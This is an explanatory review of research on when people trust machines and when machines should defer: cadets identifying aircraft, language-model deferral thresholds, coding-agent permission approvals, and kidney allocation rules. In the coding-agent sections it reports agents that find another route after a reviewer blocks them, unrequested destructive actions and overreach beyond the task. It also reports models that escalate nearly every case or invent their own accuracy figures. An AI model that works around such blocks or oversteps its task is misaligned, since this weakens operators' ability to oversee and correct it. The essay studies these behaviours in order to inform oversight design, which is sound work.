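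Forecasting experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey in 2015 gave evidence that people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's. In several of them, participants predicted how well business students would do, then chose whether to base their bonus on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person. In later experiments, the three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

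Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, however, reported in 2019 that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants had usually not seen the algorithm fail, which may explain much of the difference from experiments that found distrust.

### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested both tendencies in an online experiment with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, including the United States, who had done the same task in 2022. All had attended university and were 25 or younger.

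Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on the taper of the wing, the shape of the wingtip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden. They then received a recommendation, which could be right or wrong, and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. These three variations make eight conditions, and in a ninth there was no recommendation.

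To measure over-reliance and distrust, Kahn and colleagues used the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture:

| AI advice in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to follow correct advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

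The percentages are shares of all these trials, whether the advice was right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias but no less prone to algorithm aversion.

The second conclusion is weak because the count of algorithm aversion seems to include people who already agreed with the machine. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice, so the 516 must include nearly all of them. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received correct advice and kept the same answer apparently counts as averse.

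If half the advice was correct, cadets received correct advice in about 258 trials and switched in about 29 of them. They had scored 77 percent in practice, so perhaps 59 of their first answers in those trials were wrong, and they accepted the correction about half the time. By the same calculation, the public, who scored 52 percent in practice, accepted it about a fifth of the time. These estimates are rough, since the later rounds had a time limit and people may have improved with practice. But the two groups could differ greatly in their willingness to take correct advice, despite the nearly equal rates of 44 and 45 percent.

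Refusing to switch counts as "aversion" only if the machine's accuracy warranted more trust. With four correct and four incorrect conditions, the advice was right only about half the time, so a cadet with 77 percent accuracy would have done best to ignore it. Participants didn't know the machine's accuracy and could judge it only from the description of its testing.

Cadets did pay attention to that description. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the source was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, and hardly distinguished between AI and human analysts. Members of the public switched in 11.7 and 11.4 percent of cases, respectively. A summary table in the same paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high as these figures imply, so the difference between the groups is more informative than the rates themselves.

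Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, though they say they cannot prove it. Cadets knew more about AI than the public. But in the statistical model, AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice, which counts somewhat against this explanation. The groups also differed in nationality, the share of men (72 percent against 43 percent) and survey date, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. An experiment that trained a random half of the cadets would give a clearer answer.

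### Should the machine allow for regret?

Jiang and Wang would build operators' feelings about errors into the machine. They consider it neither feasible nor moral to make people think mechanically, so they want the robot to adopt the person's way of deciding. They also cite evidence that teams perform better when their members share a mental model. In the later study, they add that operators find the regret model's decisions more acceptable, because a fresh operator will make an extra effort to avoid errors, while a tired one would rather not be called for a small improvement. An operator who had just answered 970 calls might disagree, and the study did not ask any operators.

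Sugden argues that most people recognise regret in themselves, and that someone who takes it into account when deciding is still maximizing the expected value of what they will experience. On this view regret is a real harm, like pain or fatigue. Peter Wakker, an economist at the same session, disagreed and called such theories irrational.

The best-known objection is that regret can lead to choices that go round in a circle. Suppose three robots handle glass, metal and card, each equally often, with these damage costs:

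| | Glass | Metal | Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Robot B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| Robot C | $30 | $10 | $20 |

All three robots cost $20 on average. B is $10 worse than A on glass and metal but $20 better on card, and under the invented curve the single large difference outweighs the two small ones. A company that used this curve would therefore prefer B to A and, for the same reason, C to B and A to C. If it started with A and paid 50 cents for each switch, it would end up with A again and be $1.50 poorer. Sugden saw no real justification for ruling out such circular preferences, but few companies would accept them in their software. Jiang and Wang's search model avoids them by scoring every place in the queue against the same alternative, the robot's own detection.

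Even when its choices don't go in circles, the regret model costs more than necessary on average. In the first warehouse example, using it costs $2 more per pick, or $20,000 over 10,000 picks. A person who makes that choice at least avoids some painful feelings, but a robot has no such feelings, and a worker may not feel responsible for an item that the robot decided to pick up. The Clemson students answered as if the choice were their own, so their curves may overstate the regret that a worker would feel about a robot's choice.

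The case for including regret therefore rests largely on acceptance. Suppose picks cost an average of $4 by robot and $12 by worker, and the regret model adds $2 to the cost of 5 percent of picks, or 10 cents per pick overall. Switching the robots off loses $8 per pick, so the regret model is worth its cost if it reduces the share of time that workers keep them off by more than 1.25 percentage points. Until somebody measures whether it does, expected cost is the better default. If operators reject the machine, letting them adjust its decisions slightly may be a cheaper way to win them over, as it was in the forecasting experiments.

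### Choices with nothing at stake

The Clemson students received a flat $10, so their answers describe how they imagined a loss would feel. The cadets earned 0.1 percent of their course points for completing the survey, and misidentifying an aircraft carried no penalty. An officer who fires on a friendly aircraft kills people and may face a court martial. Fear of these consequences could strengthen anticipated regret, or it could make the officer check the machine's advice more carefully, and neither experiment can show which effect would be larger.

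Blame may also change which error an operator tries hardest to avoid. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results were the same. An operator who expects an inquiry, which the cadets' task did not involve, may therefore prefer whatever the system does by default.

Experiments are too short to give people much experience with a machine. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the AI in it was wrong about half the time. An operator may see a good system give correct advice hundreds of times before its first mistake. In a review that Kahn and colleagues quote, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets' 8.3 percent could therefore be too low for officers who have used a dependable system for a year.

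A plant can get closer to real conditions by inserting test alarms into ordinary shifts. If operators can't tell which alarms are tests, they have to treat each one as possibly real. The plant can then count the warnings they wrongly dismiss and the false ones they accept.

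## Experiments with language models that may act or ask

Researchers can use test alarms to measure how well operators judge a machine. They can also test whether a machine defers to an operator at the right times, which matters more as companies hand decisions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model that can approve loans or delete files has no deferral threshold written in its code, so researchers have to infer it from the model's behavior.

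DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this for eight models from four developers, a smaller and a larger one from each. They built four tasks from records of human decisions. The models had to predict whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether crowd workers had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer had rated higher.

Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read the case and a sentence about how predictable such cases were, for example that the lender had approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then made a prediction. In the second, it chose to implement its prediction or escalate the case to a person. The stated percentage differed between groups of cases, so DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could plot how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the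 points and took the accuracy at which it crossed a 50 percent escalation rate as the model's implicit threshold.

The experiments also included the same cases without the stated accuracy. How often a model asks then depends on its own estimate of its accuracy, which can be inferred from the line relating stated accuracy to how often the model asks. Suppose a model asks in about 60 percent of cases when the prompt gives its accuracy as 70 percent, and in about 30 percent when the prompt gives it as 90 percent. The line crosses 50 percent at an accuracy of about 77 percent, which is the model's threshold. If the model asks in about 40 percent of cases when the prompt gives no figure, its implied estimate of its own accuracy is about 83 percent. This assumes that removing the figure changes nothing else. A model that asks more often just because the prompt contains less information would look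 underconfident.

### Thresholds that nobody chose

Every model asked less often as the stated accuracy rose, but their thresholds differed widely. The last column of the table below gives the cost ratio at which each threshold would be optimal under the deferral rule.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error ÷ cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
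| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100 percent means that, on the fitted line, the model asks about most cases even when the stated accuracy is perfect, which no cost ratio could justify. The other thresholds aren't mistakes, because these prompts gave no costs, but a company that installs one of these models gets a cost ratio that it never chose. If it replaced GPT-5-nano with the larger GPT-5-mini, its software would treat errors as about twice as costly as asking, instead of 11 times as costly. Larger models don't always ask less, since the larger Qwen model asks more than the smaller one. The thresholds are approximate, because some models' rates of asking went up and down instead of following a line.

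The models also misjudged their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared the implied estimate with the actual accuracy for 304 combinations of model and type of case, and found overconfidence in 201. Average accuracy was between 75 and 80 percent for every model, while the implied estimates ran from 76 to 97 percent. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied estimate of 80 percent and an actual accuracy of 78. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan applications and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some Wikipedia comments. Moving the threshold couldn't correct both errors, but it would help with Qwen3.5-9B, which was overconfident on nearly everything.

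A model's confidence poorly predicted its threshold for acting without asking, so a company has to measure both. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest implied estimate of its own accuracy, 97 percent, but still asked about most cases.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried six of the models on a fifth set of cases, from a survey about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The models asked in 68 to 98 percent of these cases, and removing the accuracy figure made little difference. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju think the models recognized that such questions have no correct answer. The subject itself may also make a model ask more often. Qwen3.5-9B predicted 61 percent of the survey answers correctly, which is above its threshold on the other tasks, yet it asked in 68 percent of the cases.

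### Stating the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that implementing a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75 percent the best threshold. They also let the models reason longer before answering. The table gives the share of cases in which each model made the lower-cost choice at that ratio.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
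| Costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The prompts in the first and third rows don't give the ratio of 4, so those rows only show how close a model's default behavior happens to come to it. The second and fourth rows are a fairer comparison because both state the costs. Between them, extra reasoning added 15 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 11 for GPT-5-mini. Without the costs, reasoning made Qwen3.5-9B's predictions more accurate, but the model also asked less often, and the two effects cancelled out.

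These scores count every wrong choice equally, although some cost far more than others. If asking costs 1 and an error costs 4, acting at 74 percent accuracy has an expected cost of 1.04, so the regret from not asking is 0.04. At 55 percent accuracy, the regret is 0.80. The total regret from 13 wrong choices in 100 may therefore be very small or quite large, depending on how many of them fall near the threshold.

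### What the fine-tuned model learned

The highest scores came from fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on chosen examples. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt and apply the deferral rule. The model then made the right choice in 98 to 100 percent of test cases, including those about films, which were not in its training examples.

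The model had little to do to reach this score, because the prompt gave it the accuracy. A company that has such a figure for every case could do the rest with one line of ordinary code. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the figure, the model made one up, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and its score fell to about 84 percent.

Even the 84 percent score makes the model look better than it is. The test used cost ratios of 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 50, for which the best thresholds are 50, 75, 87.5, 90, 95 and 98 percent. A model that assumed an accuracy of 80 percent for every case would act at the first two ratios and ask at the other four. Those choices would usually be right, because few cases are predictable enough to justify acting at the higher ratios. At a ratio of 4, the best choice depends much more on the case, and the fine-tuned model scored only between 48 and 68 percent. It had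 learned to apply the deferral rule but not to estimate its own chance of being right, which is harder.

The experiment also counts any disagreement with what a person did as an error. That makes sense for films, where the goal is to predict the viewer's preference. But if a lender turned down someone who would have repaid, the experiment counts a model that also refuses as right and one that approves the loan as wrong. This scoring sets the human error rate to zero. The results therefore show when a model should ask in order to imitate people, but a model meant to make good loans may need to ask in different cases.

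### Separate costs for false positives and misses

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assigned the same cost to every wrong prediction. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, varied the costs of false positives and false negatives separately. They wrote 200 short cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as credit-card default, hospital readmission and machine failure. The model first estimated the probability of the event five times, from prompts that didn't mention costs or actions. Then, in a new conversation, it received the same case with a decision to make, and gave both a probability and a choice.

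| Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative | Act if the probability is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 17% |
| 1 | 10 | 9% |

Each decision came in eight wordings, including an insurance purchase, a bet and a plain statement that one error is ten times as bad as the other. The threshold was the same in all eight.

This design separates two failures. A model may make a choice that contradicts its stated probability, or it may change the probability because the stakes have changed. A model that raises the probability because a miss would be terrible counts the cost twice, once in the probability and once in the expected cost. If it puts the chance of a machine failure at 5 percent, and the threshold for stopping the machine is 9 percent, it should leave the machine running. If reading about the cost of a failure raises its estimate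 to 21 percent, it will stop the machine even though the risk hasn't changed.

Yamin and colleagues tested six small models of the kind a company might run on its own computers to keep data private. When the models had to answer without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they had just given. Mentioning the costs also shifted their estimates by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation. Reasoning step by step reduced the contradictions to 5 to 8 percent of choices in three of the models. Larger commercial models do better, and earlier tests cited in the paper found them fairly coherent.

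Fine-tuning helped here too. Each training answer kept the model's own first estimate and added the choice that followed from it. Among models trained to reason in steps, the best three then contradicted themselves in fewer than 2 percent of cases with familiar wordings. The models applied the costs about as well to new subjects, but worse when the wording was new. When the training left out a whole class of wordings, such as bets and trades, models trained to give short answers still contradicted themselves in 16 to 43 percent of those cases. Three of the models trained to reason did worse on such wordings than before training. They seem to have learned the familiar forms of the problem better than the rule.

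In a further test, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs in half of the cases with an irrelevant fact of similar length, such as that the intervention takes 45 minutes. A probability alone cannot determine the right choice in these cases, so the model should name the missing cost and make no choice. A missing cost is a different reason to ask a person than low confidence, and a deferral threshold cannot detect it. Without training or step-by-step reasoning, the models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in 11 to 43 percent of all cases. A model that always answered "nothing is missing" would have scored about 50 percent.

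Fine-tuning on short answers raised this to 85 percent for the weakest model and at least 93 percent for the others, but the fine-tuned models still chose wrongly in 12 to 27 percent of the complete cases. Yamin and colleagues therefore had one model check for missing costs and pass complete cases to another trained only on decisions. For five of the six models, the pair handled 88 to 99 percent of all cases correctly.

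A similar check might have helped the model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained, which made up an accuracy figure when it had none. But Yamin and colleagues withheld only costs, and their models always had to state a probability. Nothing in the training made those probabilities more accurate. A model that puts the chance of a leak at 2 percent when it is really 40 percent can ignore the alarm and still be coherent.

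### How often people let coding agents act

In everyday use, people influence how often a machine asks before acting. The best records of this come from coding agents, which are language models that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. They typically ask permission before running risky commands, and the developer can approve each command or turn the questions off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on the company's own agent, Claude Code. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic reads this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in. The agent stopped to ask questions more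 than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not have stopped at the right moments.

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97 percent of individual requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes using a second model to review the requests. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company, 720 would otherwise have needed a person's approval. The reviewing model approved 713 and blocked 7. In 4 of those 7 cases the agent found another way to continue, so a person had to answer only 3 requests.

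### Why approvals say little about error costs

When developers approve every command, we can't tell from the log how much they think errors cost. Skipping a check makes sense whenever the check costs more than the harm it would prevent, which depends on how often commands are harmful, how often a check would catch a harmful one, and how much the harm costs. Suppose a check takes ten seconds of a developer's time, worth 25 cents. If one command in 1,000 is harmful and checks always catch it, skipping them saves money only when the harm costs less than $250. If one command in 10,000 is harmful and checks catch a tenth of those, the limit is $25,000.

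A person may click to approve without making a judgment. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired, and advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Software that learned from such approvals when to stop asking would treat a tired developer as one who doesn't mind errors.

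Developers' stated concerns about risk also fit poorly with how they approve agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents. More than 60 percent were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, and 68 percent about leaked secrets, yet 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. That share was 70 percent among those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43 percent among those who didn't. Careless approval might lead people to discover incidents, so the difference doesn't show that knowing about incidents causes carelessness. Developers of safety-critical systems, where errors presumably do the most harm, were more likely than others to report approving actions without close review for six of seven types of action.

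Comparisons between types of action are somewhat more useful. Wu and colleagues found that 21 percent of developers often approved, with little scrutiny, requests to read secrets or other sensitive files, compared with 36 percent for access to the internet or outside tools. This suggests that developers consider reading sensitive files more dangerous, but it does not show how much more. Anthropic reports that users reject 3 percent of single commands and 39 percent of the agent's plans, but a plan can be unsatisfactory without being dangerous. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent) or chosen a poor approach (54 percent), and only 34 percent cited risky commands.

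Anthropic has also tried to grade the harm directly. In its February study, a model judged 0.8 percent of about a million actions to be irreversible, but the study's example is an email to a customer, which may do no harm. For the August report, a model used a scale from 0 to 10 to grade sessions that a safety system had flagged. Deleting rows from a live database counts as 7 and leaking a company's entire source code as 10. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in "auto mode", where a model reviews the commands. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall. The scale ranks harms without showing how many times worse a 10 is than a 7, so it can't supply the error costs that an expected-cost calculation needs.

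### A dangerous command as a test

Anthropic learned more from an experiment much like inserting a test alarm into a shift. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent, and at one point replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing. Auto mode judged the same commands:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
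| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 percent. This case-by-case comparison, which courts and hospitals can't make, heavily favours the machine. But the testers were not protecting their own work, and developers who are may do better. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product.

The more basic limitation is that every command in the comparison was dangerous, so it measures misses but not false positives. A rule that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. OpenAI's similar reviewer approved 99.1 percent of real requests, so at most 0.9 percent were false positives. Suppose auto mode needlessly blocks 1 percent more of the safe commands than people do. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, auto mode has the lower expected cost as long as a miss costs at least 13 times as much as a needless block. If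 one in 100,000 is dangerous, a miss has to cost about 1,300 times as much. Either ratio may well hold, since a blocked agent usually finds another way and a deleted database can ruin a company. Auto mode also saves the time that people spend answering requests.

Referring the right cases to a person doesn't help if the person approves them anyway. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, in which 7 of 18 actions went beyond the task. An automated reviewer allowed 8 actions and referred 10 to the user, including all 7 overreaching ones. Salerno and colleagues, who summarize the results for 113 participants, report that people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up. Rules that participants had written in advance blocked even fewer of these actions.

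Asking less often might make people more careful. Anthropic's testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Even 17 percent is very low, so there is a limit to how much asking less often could help by itself with people like these. Anthropic still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is good advice only if they check their own systems much more carefully than the testers checked someone else's.

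## Records of past decisions: medical triage and kidney allocation

Anthropic could compare its testers with auto mode case by case because it knew the right answer to every request. Past records seldom allow this, but some medical records come close. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) used photographs of the back of the eye that several doctors had graded independently. The paper treated automation as a choice of which cases to give the algorithm, whereas most comparisons of doctors and algorithms at the time assumed that a hospital would automate every case or none.

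The photographs show whether a patient has diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. Doctors grade each one from 1 to 5, and a patient at grade 3 or above needs a specialist. For the test photographs, doctors also discussed each case and agreed on a grade, which served as the right answer. The doctors' error rate on a photograph is the share of individual grades that would lead to the wrong decision about whether to send the patient to a specialist.

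The algorithm's error rate was harder to obtain, because its scores were not calibrated probabilities. Raghu and colleagues drew one doctor's grade at random for each photograph and counted the referrals. They then calculated the probability that a given photograph would be among that many of the algorithm's highest-scoring photographs. If that probability is 80 percent and the agreed grade is below 3, the algorithm's error rate on that photograph is 80 percent.

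A clinic has no agreed grade for a new patient, so Raghu and colleagues trained two more networks to predict these errors. One predicts whether doctors will disagree about a photograph, and the other predicts whether the algorithm will get it wrong. The algorithm grades the photographs where its predicted advantage is largest, and the doctors spend their time on the rest. If the doctors have enough time to grade every photograph once and the algorithm takes half of them, two doctors can grade each remaining photograph.

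Doctors alone made errors on about 5.5 percent of photographs and the algorithm alone on 4 percent. Dividing the photographs between them reduced the rate to about 3.5 percent. The doctors had the lower error rate on only about 5 percent of photographs, so some of the gain probably came from second opinions on hard cases. Raghu and colleagues chose the best division by trying many on the test photographs, which makes the 3.5 percent slightly optimistic, but a range of divisions had lower error rates than either the doctors or the algorithm alone. Ranking the photographs by true error rates instead of predicted ones gave much better results. A clinic may therefore gain more from predicting whether the doctors or the algorithm will be wrong than from a slightly better diagnosis.

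Some hospitals may consider an algorithm's error worse than a doctor's. Based on average error rates alone, they should keep the doctors once an algorithm's error counts about 1.4 times as much. But the algorithm made no errors on the 35 percent of photographs where it was most certain, or on 44 percent when the two extra networks did the ranking. Raghu and colleagues conclude that automating such a group can make sense even if an algorithm's errors count for much more. However, an algorithm with a true error rate of 0.3 percent could still make no errors on 1,000 photographs. If its errors count 100 times as much as a doctor's, that rate is as bad as a doctor being wrong 30 percent of the time.

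Raghu and colleagues trained the diagnostic network on every photograph, including the kinds that would later go to doctors. In *Regression Under Human Assistance*, De, Okati and colleagues (2019) choose which cases the model will handle and fit the model to those cases at the same time. Suppose eight patients have a severity of 1, and two others have a severity of 3 because of a rare condition that a doctor would recognize. A simple model trained on all ten might predict 1.4 for everyone. If the clinic then sent the two rare cases to a doctor, the model's predictions for the other eight would still be 0.4 too high. A model trained only on those eight would predict 1.

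Finding the best division exactly takes too long when there are many cases, so De and colleagues build it up step by step with a method that provably comes within a known distance of the best. On their data, this method did much better than an adaptation of the earlier approach. But a model trained only on the cases assigned to it is likely to do worse on the others, so a clinic that runs short of doctors can't safely let the model take over their cases.

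### Keeping a kidney in sequence or taking it out

In 2023, nearly 30 percent of the kidneys that American surgeons recovered from deceased donors were never transplanted, despite a severe shortage. National rules rank the compatible patients for each kidney, and a local procurement organization offers it to them in that order. The kidney deteriorates while the offers go out. If the organization expects this to take too long, it can place the kidney out of sequence, which is faster but bypasses patients with higher priority. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) studies when software should make this choice.

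Their models estimate *p*, the probability that one of the first 100 patients on the list will accept the kidney. If nobody does, keeping it in sequence was a miss, because a usable organ may go to waste. If somebody would have, taking it out of sequence was a false positive. (Pollack and colleagues use the two labels the other way round.) They set the cost of a miss at 1 and the cost of a false positive at β, which gives these expected costs:

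- keep in sequence: 1 − *p*
- take out of sequence: β*p*

The two expected losses are equal at *p* = 1/(1 + β), which is the plant's shutdown threshold in another form. Pollack and colleagues set β at 0.5 for most of their results, so the threshold is 2/3. A kidney with a 60 percent chance of early acceptance has an expected loss of 0.40 in sequence and 0.30 out of sequence, so it should leave the sequence even though one of the first 100 patients would probably have accepted it.

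The estimate of *p* may be wrong, so the software acts only when the uncertainty can't change the choice. Two models sort kidneys into groups by simple rules about the donor and the organ. One is a single decision tree, and the other is a set of 80 rules taken from a larger collection of trees. Each group has a 99 percent confidence interval for the share of its kidneys that had an early taker. The model keeps a kidney in sequence if its group's whole interval is above the threshold and takes it out if the whole interval is below. If the threshold falls inside the interval, the model gives no answer.

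The software follows the two models when they agree. If only one gives an answer, the software follows that one. If neither does, or their answers conflict, it leaves the decision about the kidney to a person.

### How much the rules can settle

Pollack and colleagues used records of 143,821 kidneys from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to June 2025, and set aside 21,574 of them for the final test. Early takers had accepted 65.5 percent of the test kidneys. The rules settled 93.5 percent of the choices, leaving 1,393 kidneys undecided. For 1,043 of these, neither model produced an answer, and for the other 350, the two models produced contradictory answers.

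A more complex model, whose reasoning is much harder to inspect, reviewed these cases in place of a person. The table compares average costs per kidney at β = 0.5.

| Kidneys | Share of all | Simple rules | Complex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both simple models agree | 79.4% | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Only the tree has an answer | 7.8% | 0.287 | 0.224 |
| Only the rule set has an answer | 6.4% | 0.267 | 0.222 |
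| Deferred | 6.5% | | 0.202 |
| All, with the complex model deciding deferred cases | 100% | 0.143 | 0.131 |

Keeping every kidney in sequence would have produced an average loss of 0.345. A fixed cut-off on the Kidney Donor Profile Index, the standard quality score, produced an average loss of 0.245. The simple rules therefore achieve most of the possible reduction, and doctors can read them.

The rules do worst on the kidneys for which only one model has an answer. If the software also deferred these to a reviewer, the overall cost would fall from 0.143 to 0.135, but the reviewer would handle 20.6 percent of kidneys instead of 6.5 percent. Assuming a person does as well as the complex model, the extra reviews are worthwhile if each costs less than about 0.055, or roughly one-eighteenth of the cost of a miss.

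The 93.5 percent can also include hard cases, because the intervals describe groups, and a group with a lot of data can have a narrow interval just below the threshold. Suppose early takers accept between 62 and 65 percent of the kidneys in one group. The software takes the whole group out of sequence, at an average error cost of about 0.32 per kidney, because the rule can't identify the ones that would have found a taker. A transplant surgeon who could identify them would avoid most of that cost. As the records grow, the intervals will shrink and the software will defer less, even if individual kidneys are no easier to judge. The rule defers when there is too little data to support a choice. It doesn't compare the machine with the person who would take over, as the deferral threshold does.

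### How the answer moves with the cost ratio

Pollack and colleagues tried seven values of β from 0.1 to 9, which move the threshold from 91 percent down to 10 percent. The rules settled the smallest share of kidneys near β = 1, where the threshold is 50 percent. The intervals they publish show what happens to particular groups:

| Group of kidneys | Early acceptance | β = 0.25 (threshold 80%) | β = 0.5 (67%) | β = 1 (50%) | β = 2 (33%) |
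|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor quality score, heavy scarring | 2–7% | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Good score, some scarring | 49–71% | Out | Defer | Defer | In |
| Middling score, little scarring, good blood test | 68–76% | Out | In | In | In |
| Good score, little scarring | 89–94% | In | In | In | In |

Two people would route the third group in opposite directions if one thought bypassing a patient was a quarter as bad as a miss and the other thought it was half as bad. No improvement in prediction would settle that disagreement.

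The best policy for a robot also depends on the cost of an error. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) studied programs that recognize what a person is doing and either act on their prediction or fall back on something safer. They varied the cost of an error from half to 20 times the cost of deferring. At half, the policy with the lowest expected cost accepted every prediction. At 20 times, it often deferred, and the highest uncertainty at which the robot should still act fell from 1.0 to 0.236.

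On their main test data, the program was wrong in 36.5 percent of all cases and in 19.9 percent of the tenth it was most confident about. Acting on that tenth is therefore better than deferring only if an error costs less than about five times as much as a deferral. Switching the method for measuring uncertainty changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In a simple simulation of a robot choosing a way through a passage, the collision rate rose from 7 to 35 percent as the robot acted alone more often. Different uncertainty measures gave nearly the same rate when the robot acted alone equally often. Collisions and costs rose substantially if the robot drove straight on instead of waiting when it deferred, so the cost of deferring depends on what the robot does when it defers.

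### When software should depart from past practice

Decisions and deferrals are both based on past acceptances, but transplant centres may have been refusing good kidneys. Pollack and colleagues therefore had a language-model agent compare the 113 rules that settle cases with medical research that it found. The agent recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for 8. If a hospital followed all this advice, the share of kidneys open to automation would fall from 93.5 to 81.0 percent.

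All eight reversals would put kidneys back in sequence. Six concern high creatinine in the donor's blood, a sign that the kidneys were not working well. Studies of transplanted kidneys suggest that this kind of injury does not necessarily shorten the life of the transplant, so centres may be refusing these kidneys too quickly. The agent had been instructed to give priority to exactly these rules, which makes the result less of a discovery. No doctor has confirmed the results.

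Even if the research is right, the reversal may not help. In one of these groups, early takers accepted somewhere between 16 and 53 percent of kidneys. At a 35 percent chance of acceptance, the expected loss is 0.65 from keeping a kidney in sequence and 0.18 from taking it out. Even a good kidney will deteriorate if centres keep refusing it. Pollack and colleagues acknowledge that one such rule would also require clinicians to change their behaviour. Until they do, evidence that a kidney is better than its reputation seems to be a reason to find a willing centre for it quickly.

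Practice also changes over time. Early takers accepted 72 percent of kidneys in the earlier years of the data and 58 percent in the later years. A rule that was right in 2017 may be wrong now, even if there has been no new medical research.

### The outcome of the action not taken

Raghu and colleagues could check both the algorithm and the doctor against an agreed grade for every photograph. For kidneys, nobody knows what would have happened if the other route had been taken. Pollack and colleagues excluded 16,056 kidneys whose donors' records showed a placement out of sequence, so that the rest would reflect normal offers. Their data therefore contain no results for out-of-sequence placement, one of the two actions that the software chooses between.

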